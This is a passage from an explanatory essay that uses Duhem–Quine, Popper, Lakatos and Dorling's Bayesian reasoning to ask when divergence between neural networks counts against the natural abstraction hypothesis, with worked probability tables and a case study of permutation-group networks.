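| Standard-sign | 4 × 4 | 100 |
| Second 5 × 5 irrep | 5 × 5 | 144 |
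| 6 × 6 irrep | 6 × 6 | 400 |

This explains why standard is more common than standard-sign, although their matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues report that networks learn an irrep more often the fewer neurons it needs, but three of the six irreps are about equally common, so the match is weaker than their description implies. The table also suggests that the networks may have been too narrow to learn the 6 × 6 irrep, which none of them learned. The main networks had 128 neurons, and the widest in the width experiment had 256. If limited width is the reason, some networks with well over 400 neurons should learn the irrep. The four Transformers trained on five objects never learned it, but they had a different design, and four runs are too few to settle the question.

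The requirement isn't strict, because some networks with 128 neurons learned both 5 × 5 irreps or combinations that would need more neurons than they had. The first network in the earlier table would need at least 163 neurons to use all four of its irreps fully, so it must have used some only partially. That may be why its loss was the highest of the four networks.

The best explanation for most of the variation is that several selections of irreps are sufficient for the task and the starting weights determine which one a network reaches. For example, one Transformer for six objects used only 5d-b and still had a loss of about 0.000002. A theoretical result supports the role of the starting weights. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, under an idealised form of training, each neuron in a two-layer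 network almost surely converges towards a single irrep. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, random starting weights spread the neurons evenly across the irreps.

This does not explain why trained networks use so few irreps. If 128 neurons settled independently and evenly on 56 frequencies, they would cover about 50 of them, and 512 neurons would almost certainly cover all 56. The actual networks had at most 15, and the Transformers had three or four, although they had enough neurons for more. Something in ordinary training must therefore concentrate the neurons on a few frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that encoding the inputs through two successive matrices, as their networks do, may favour a small number of irreps.

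### From a known menu to models of the world

Group composition is unusual because one irrep or a few frequencies can be enough for the whole task. A model of the physical world has to make many kinds of prediction, and a concept of trees can't replace a concept of temperature, so networks of the same size should have fewer substitutes available.

Chughtai and colleagues hope that researchers can eventually build a "periodic table" of features for real tasks. Mathematicians had already provided one for groups, but researchers with full access to very small networks still disagreed about whether the features were irreps or cosets. Nobody has a comparable list for photographs or text. If two of the addition networks scored zero for similarity, a researcher could look up their frequencies and find that both sets came from the same 56. Two language models with a low score may have learned different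 features from a shared set, or there may be no shared set.

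## When divergence should count against the hypothesis

If two language models get a low similarity score, researchers have to decide whether it counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis or against something else they assumed. The hypothesis doesn't predict any particular score by itself. To derive a high one, a researcher also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as:

- Both networks had enough parameters for the abstractions in question.
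- Both saw enough relevant data and trained for long enough.
- Their tasks gave them a reason to learn the same abstractions.
- The measure detects shared abstractions at the chosen tolerance.

A low score means that the hypothesis and these assumptions can't all be true, but we can't deduce from the score which one is false. If the hypothesis is true and each of the four assumptions independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one assumption is false.

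Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and it affects even the best theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, Newton's laws don't predict what we will see in the night sky until we add the positions, masses and velocities of the planets.

When a prediction fails, either the theory or an assumption used to test it may be wrong, and astronomy has examples of both. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could detect this until 1838. The theory was right, and the false assumption was that telescopes were good enough to see the shift. In the other example, Mercury's orbit turned in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Astronomers kept the theory for decades and looked for another cause, but the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

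### Ad hoc and progressive rescues

The philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos proposed different ways to tell a reasonable defense of a theory from an excuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper let scientists save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, as long as the change led to new predictions that might turn out false. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be and found Neptune in 1846.

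Popper called an attempt to rescue a theory ad hoc if it led to no new falsifiable predictions. He used Marxism as an example, arguing that its predictions about the collapse of capitalism had failed and that its supporters blamed counter-revolutionaries without saying what these people had done or what we should now expect.

Popper's test requires an explanation to make a prediction that could fail, so it is ad hoc to say only that the smaller network lacked capacity. The explanation becomes legitimate, even if it turns out to be wrong, once it is specific enough to check. An example is the claim that the layer has 64 units and needs about 100 to store this distinction, which anyone can test by widening the layer to 128 units and seeing whether it then stores the distinction.

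Lakatos judged a series of theories rather than a single adjustment to one. In his account, scientists protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the core would be the claim that the world favours a small, discrete set of abstractions, and the belt would include assumptions about capacity, data and measurement. The series is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise it is degenerating, although it may recover later.

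Lakatos also required new predictions to be surprising, given rival theories and what was already known. A defender therefore earns little credit for predicting that wider networks will look more alike, since researchers have known this since 2018 and rival accounts can explain it. Predicting which abstraction a network will acquire next, and at what width, would be more impressive. Halley made this kind of prediction when he used Newton's theory to work out when and where a particular comet would return.

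In his earlier work on mathematics, Lakatos warned against rescuing a claim only by narrowing it. Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The total for a picture frame is 0. A mathematician could save the conjecture by excluding polyhedra with holes, but repeated exclusions could eventually reduce it to the claim that the formula holds for the polyhedra that satisfy it. Excluding all polyhedra with holes also rules out some that satisfy the formula. A cube with a square hole drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, which gives a total of 2.

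Excluding all small networks from the natural abstraction hypothesis would likewise narrow the hypothesis and discard small networks that do agree with larger ones, such as the 410-million-parameter language models that learned skills in much the same order as larger models.

Neither test determines how much a particular divergence should lower our confidence. Mayo (1996) notes in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Lakatos even conceded that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively" in this way. For example, a capacity excuse predicts that a wider network will learn more, which may well be true even if every network develops its own features and the hypothesis is false.

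### Dorling's account of where blame falls

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used probabilities to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the other assumptions behind the prediction. His main example is the Moon, which appeared to be speeding up very slowly. Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, and astronomers hailed the explanation as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment.

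Dorling wanted to know whether they were being dogmatic. Let T be Newton's theory and H the auxiliary assumption that nothing else, such as friction from the tides, noticeably affected the Moon's apparent speed. He used odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If T and H together rule out the observation, and T does no better or worse than its rivals once H is false, the odds on T after the observation are

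o′(T) = o(T) / (1 + r × o(H)),

where r is the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories that would produce the observation even if H were true.

Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer of the time gave T a probability of 0.9 and H a probability of 0.6. He put r at 0.02, because nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory also failed to explain the effect. The odds on T then fall from 9 to 9/(1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.7, so its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability of H falls from 0.6 to about 0.003, so the astronomers were right to blame H.

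T survived mainly because its rivals did no better. Even when Dorling made T less probable than H at the start, giving T a probability of 0.6 and H a probability of 0.9, T fell only to 0.56, while H fell to 0.067. He contrasted this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Most rival theories predicted that living standards would rise, so when they rose, the result counted much more heavily against Marx's theory.

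The value of r for the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on which learners diverge. Suppose H is the assumption that capacity was ample, and that the hypothesis and H each have a prior probability of 0.5. If two networks have the same design and data, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also predicts that they will agree. With r at 0.02, a divergence lowers the probability of the natural abstraction hypothesis only to 0.495, but lowers that of H to 0.01. If the networks differ in design, data and goals, most rival hypotheses predict that they will diverge. With r at 0.8, a divergence lowers the natural abstraction hypothesis to 0.36 and H to 0.29. Divergence between learners that differ in these ways is therefore a better test of the hypothesis, provided the hypothesis predicts that they will agree.

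### One divergence in numbers

Dorling's formula assumes that divergence is impossible if the hypothesis is true and capacity was ample. The subset claim isn't that strict, so the following example allows for some divergence in that case. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, and so does the claim that capacity was binding, meaning that at least one learner had too little for the abstractions in question. Suppose also that the two claims are independent, and that divergence has a probability of 0.9 if both are true, 0.1 if the hypothesis is true but capacity was ample, and 0.8 if the hypothesis is false.

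Each of the four combinations starts at 0.25. Multiplying by the probability of divergence gives:

| | Capacity was binding | Capacity was ample |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Hypothesis false | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The total probability of divergence is 0.65, of which 0.25 comes from cases where the hypothesis is true. Observing divergence therefore lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.25/0.65 ≈ 0.38.

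If we then learn that capacity was ample, only the right-hand column remains, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to 0.025/0.225 ≈ 0.11. If we learn that capacity was binding, it rises to 0.225/0.425 ≈ 0.53. This is slightly above its starting value of 0.5 because the example makes divergence between limited learners a little more likely under the hypothesis than without it. If both probabilities of divergence were 0.8, the probability of the hypothesis would return to exactly 0.5.

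The divergence also raises the probability that capacity was binding from 0.5 to 0.65. Someone already certain of the hypothesis would put it at 0.9, since on their view hardly anything else could explain the result. A defender may sincerely find this excuse obvious, but part of that confidence comes from assuming the hypothesis in question.

If the learners had converged, the same calculation would have raised the hypothesis to 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71. The two possible results have to balance:

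0.65 × 0.38 + 0.35 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

The probability of the hypothesis before a test must equal the average of its possible probabilities afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. So anyone who counts convergence as evidence for the hypothesis must count divergence as at least some evidence against it. Divergence can lower the probability by less than convergence would raise it, as it does here, because divergence was the more likely result.

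In the discussion below *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood complained that people do not always reason this way. When he pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, he said, people agreed that this was obvious, then moved on to another part of the hypothesis without treating it as evidence against the hypothesis. One of his readers did accept that a lack of convergence among AI systems would count against it. This reader thought the hypothesis was true under a restricted set of assumptions, and that the question was how restricted they were.

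A defender of the hypothesis can keep divergence from counting against it by giving up the claim that learners converge. Harwood suggested that there might be an objectively correct set of abstractions that most learners never adopt, just as general relativity may be the right account of gravity even though many agents have no use for it or can't follow the mathematics. But convergence would no longer support this weaker claim in the same way.

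### What the verdict depends on

Changing one input at a time gives these probabilities for the hypothesis:

| Change to the example | After divergence | Then capacity proves ample | Then capacity proves binding | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Capacity had a 0.1 chance of binding | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Capacity had a 0.9 chance of binding | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
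| Limited learners diverge less under the hypothesis (0.5, not 0.9) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Ample learners diverge more under the hypothesis (0.4, not 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Divergence is less likely if the hypothesis is false (0.5, not 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| The hypothesis starts at 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A defender can keep divergence from counting against the hypothesis by being confident in advance that capacity was binding. But once that confidence exceeds 0.875, convergence starts to count against the hypothesis, as in the third row. A defender who excuses every divergence between small networks therefore can't also count every agreement between them as support.

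The fourth row applies to learners of equal size that acquire abstractions in the same order. Two such learners should agree even when both are too small to learn every abstraction. Liu and colleagues found that language models have a fairly similar learning order, which weakens limited capacity as an explanation for divergence between models of equal size. Capacity can still explain divergence between a small model and a large one, because the small model stops earlier in that order.

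In the second-to-last row, divergence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. As in Dorling's point about rivals, neither finding divergence nor failing to find it should then change our confidence in the hypothesis.

Evidence against the hypothesis also accumulates across divergences, even when each one has a possible excuse. In the original example, each divergence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Five divergences, with no evidence about capacity in any of them, would lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.09. This holds only if the cases are independent. Five comparisons involving the same undersized network would be closer to one divergence than to five.

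The details of a divergence can matter more than the fact that it happened. Dorling describes an experiment based on the idea that tiny electric currents cause magnetism. The predicted effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the idea, because without such currents there was no reason to expect anything like it.

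A small network could support the natural abstraction hypothesis in the same way. If a network too small to separate eight species merged them into the four pairs of closest relatives, it would diverge from a larger network that keeps all eight apart. Eight species can be sorted into four pairs in 105 ways, so this outcome would have a probability of only 1/105 if networks merged species at random. The result would therefore be strong evidence against random merging, but almost none against the theory that networks merge whatever looks similar in their data, because that theory also predicts it.

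Agreement can also be too good to support the hypothesis. Dorling imagines a card-guessing experiment in which the subject gets all 1,000 cards right. He would take this as evidence against extrasensory perception, since even believers regard it as delicate and unreliable, and cheating would explain a perfect result better. In the original example, if we saw convergence and then learned that capacity had been binding, the probability of the hypothesis would fall from 0.71 to 0.33. Learners too small for the shared abstractions should usually differ, so their agreement suggests that something else produced the similarity score. This happens with untrained networks, which get high similarity scores even though their weights are random.

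### Enlarging or teaching the smaller model

A defender who blames limited capacity for a divergence should be willing to check whether capacity was binding. Suppose a researcher enlarges the smaller network after the original divergence. The divergence disappears with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and capacity was binding, 0.1 if the hypothesis is true but capacity was ample, and 0.2 if the hypothesis is false. The probability of the hypothesis then rises from 0.38 to 0.72 if the divergence disappears and falls to 0.12 if it doesn't. A successful check, the probabilistic version of Lakatos's progressive rescue, leaves the hypothesis more probable than it was before the original divergence, because success was unlikely under rival theories.

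One test is to enlarge the smaller model by adding parameters while keeping the data, task and training procedure the same. If limited capacity caused the divergence, the enlarged model should learn the specific abstraction it lacked. In the four-item example, a two-dimensional learner that sees slightly more animals than plants should gain the canary/salmon distinction with a third dimension and the oak/rose distinction only with a fourth. If it gained oak/rose first, something other than usefulness would be determining the order.

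Experiments so far give mixed results. The capacity explanation fits the shortfall that Vyas and colleagues' narrow networks shared, but it fits two results from 2026 less well. In Koepke and colleagues' study, stronger language models still diverged from vision models on fine detail. Usama and Chang found a gap between hard and easy problems, and adding much larger models barely narrowed it.

This check can mislead in both directions. A similarity score can rise with width by chance, so the researcher should look for the missing abstraction itself. A larger network may also fail to acquire the abstraction because it now needs more data, even though the original was too small as well. Training four versions would separate these cases: the original, a wider one, one with more data, and a wider one with more data. If only the last acquires the abstraction, the original lacked both parameters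 and data.

One test is to teach the smaller model the missing abstraction from a few examples. If the model has spare capacity and its training never required the abstraction, it should learn it quickly and keep what it had already learned. If it has no spare capacity, it should either fail to learn the abstraction or lose something else. For example, the three-dimensional learner that distinguishes canary from salmon has no spare capacity. Showing it more plants until they outnumber animals makes it learn the oak/rose distinction and lose the canary/salmon one, whereas a four-dimensional learner would keep both.

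A yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of concepts that still fit the examples, so a learner that reliably finds the right concept after ten labels was choosing from at most about 1,000. As a control, the researcher should teach the model an arbitrary category, such as a random half of the same photographs. If the model learns "oak" no faster than the random category, the result is no evidence that it has a short list of natural candidates.

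Minniti and colleagues' experiment with numerals comes close to this check, since guidance from a hand-written procedure let a network learn most of what an ordinary network of the same size had missed. But detailed guidance on every step helps much more than a few labelled examples, so we can infer little from the experiment about how easily a network would find the concept on its own.

Teaching a network a concept can mislead the researcher, because the network may learn a shortcut that fits the examples, such as the background colour in photographs of oaks. New examples with different backgrounds would expose this. Networks also often forget old skills when they train only on new material, even if they have spare capacity. Forgetting is therefore a sign that a network is full only if the old examples stayed in the training mixture.

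### Predicting representations and measuring capability

A researcher can fit a linear function that predicts the smaller model's activations from the larger model's, then test it on new inputs. If the smaller model has a subset of the larger one's abstractions, the prediction errors should be only noise. Predicting in the opposite direction should leave structured errors, consisting of the abstractions that the smaller model lacks.

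In the four-item example, suppose each pattern's share of a representation is proportional to its eigenvalue. The full four-dimensional representation then predicts the two-dimensional one perfectly, but the two-dimensional one predicts only 10 of the other's 12 units, or 83 per cent. The two three-dimensional learners with different fine distinctions can each predict about 91 per cent of the other. An unpredicted remainder in only one direction therefore indicates nested subsets, while a remainder in both directions indicates overlapping subsets or rival abstractions. To distinguish overlapping subsets from rival abstractions, the researcher has to find out what the remainder responds to.

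Leask and colleagues ran a related check on autoencoders by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. This measured what the smaller dictionary was missing, but the subset claim also requires that it contain nothing the larger one lacks.

Even a perfect prediction from the larger model doesn't prove the subset claim. A learner that tracks both x and y predicts any weighted sum of them exactly, so all the blends in the earlier two-quantity example would pass this check. So would a small network that grouped canaries with oaks and salmon with roses, because its pattern is the sum of the canary/salmon and oak/rose distinctions. The dictionaries of coloured shapes would also pass, because adding the larger dictionary's entries for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles gives "blue", even though that dictionary has no entry for it. The check can find rival abstractions,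 but it can't show whether the smaller model uses the same discrete units as the larger one.

A linear function can also produce false agreement when the larger model has many activations and the researcher uses few inputs, because it can then fit by chance. Comparisons of language models with brain scans have the same problem.

To check whether limited capacity explains a divergence, a researcher can test both models on tasks that require the missing abstraction and on similar tasks that don't, without looking at their representations. If the smaller model lacked the capacity for the abstraction, it should do worse mainly on the tasks that require it. The two-dimensional learner, for instance, makes errors only about properties that distinguish a canary from a salmon or an oak from a rose.

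The smaller autoencoder in Leask and colleagues' study lacked an entry for the phrase "make sure". Overall scores are less informative than a specific gap like this. A small model can outscore a much larger one, as happened in Usama and Chang's study, so neither size nor an overall score would show which abstractions a model had room for.

A test can mislead if the model can pass without the abstraction. A network that recognises oaks only by their bark scores perfectly as long as the bark is visible. Poor results can also have causes unrelated to capacity, such as an unfamiliar question format. If the smaller model does as well as the larger one on varied tasks that the researcher believes require the abstraction, then either the tasks don't require it or the smaller model has it in a form that the measure didn't detect. Neither possibility supports limited capacity as the explanation for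 the divergence.

### The checks applied to two permutation networks

Chughtai and colleagues' networks for permutations of five objects make a good test case because we know all the possible irreps. Their first network learned sign, standard, standard-sign and one of the 5 × 5 irreps. Their second learned only sign and standard. A defender of the hypothesis might say that the second network, with only 128 neurons, had no room for the other two.

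The results from larger networks don't support the bounded-capacity explanation, because width had almost no effect on which irreps the successful networks learned. The neuron counts don't support it either. Using sign and standard in full takes 27 of the 128 neurons, which leaves 101, enough for the 100 that standard-sign needs.

A simple experiment would be to teach the second network standard-sign by training it to also output the trace of the standard-sign matrix for each combined permutation. The trace is the permutation's sign times one less than the number of objects it leaves in place. If the network learned this and still solved the original task, it evidently had room for more. However, it might produce the right output by multiplying its existing standard and sign features, without learning standard-sign as a separate feature.

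We can work out the third check for the networks' encodings of single permutations. If the second network contains only sign and standard, a linear function can predict its encoding exactly from the first's. In the other direction, a linear function misses standard-sign and the 5 × 5 irrep completely, because the matrix entries of different irreps are uncorrelated over all 120 permutations. If the first network gave equal shares to its four irreps, half of its encoding would be unpredicted. The two sets of irreps are nested, as the capacity excuse predicts.

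This result depends on allowing only linear functions. A function that can multiply would recover standard-sign from the second network exactly, since each standard-sign matrix is a standard matrix multiplied by the permutation's sign. An unrestricted function would leave no remainder, because the standard matrix alone identifies the permutation. The researcher has to choose the type of function beforehand, for the same reason as the tolerance.

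The network that supposedly lacked capacity had a loss on new pairs at least ten times lower than the other network's, which is the clearest evidence against limited capacity as an explanation for the divergence.

So capacity was probably ample, and in the original example that would lower the hypothesis's probability to 0.11. But the example gave divergence between learners with ample capacity a probability of only 0.1 if the hypothesis is true, which is too low for this task. Several selections of irreps are enough to solve it, so networks can easily differ even if the hypothesis is true. If the figure were 0.7, the hypothesis's probability would fall only from 0.5 to 0.47. Raising the figure merely because the networks had diverged would be an ad hoc rescue, but here the mathematics independently justifies raising it by showing that a network doesn't need every irrep.

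The case doesn't support the hypothesis either, because the mathematics guarantees that both networks draw on the same seven irreps whether or not the hypothesis is true. A more informative experiment would compare networks of different designs on a task that only one selection of abstractions can solve. The hypothesis would then predict that networks with ample capacity agree, and a defender could not explain a divergence by saying that another selection worked just as well.
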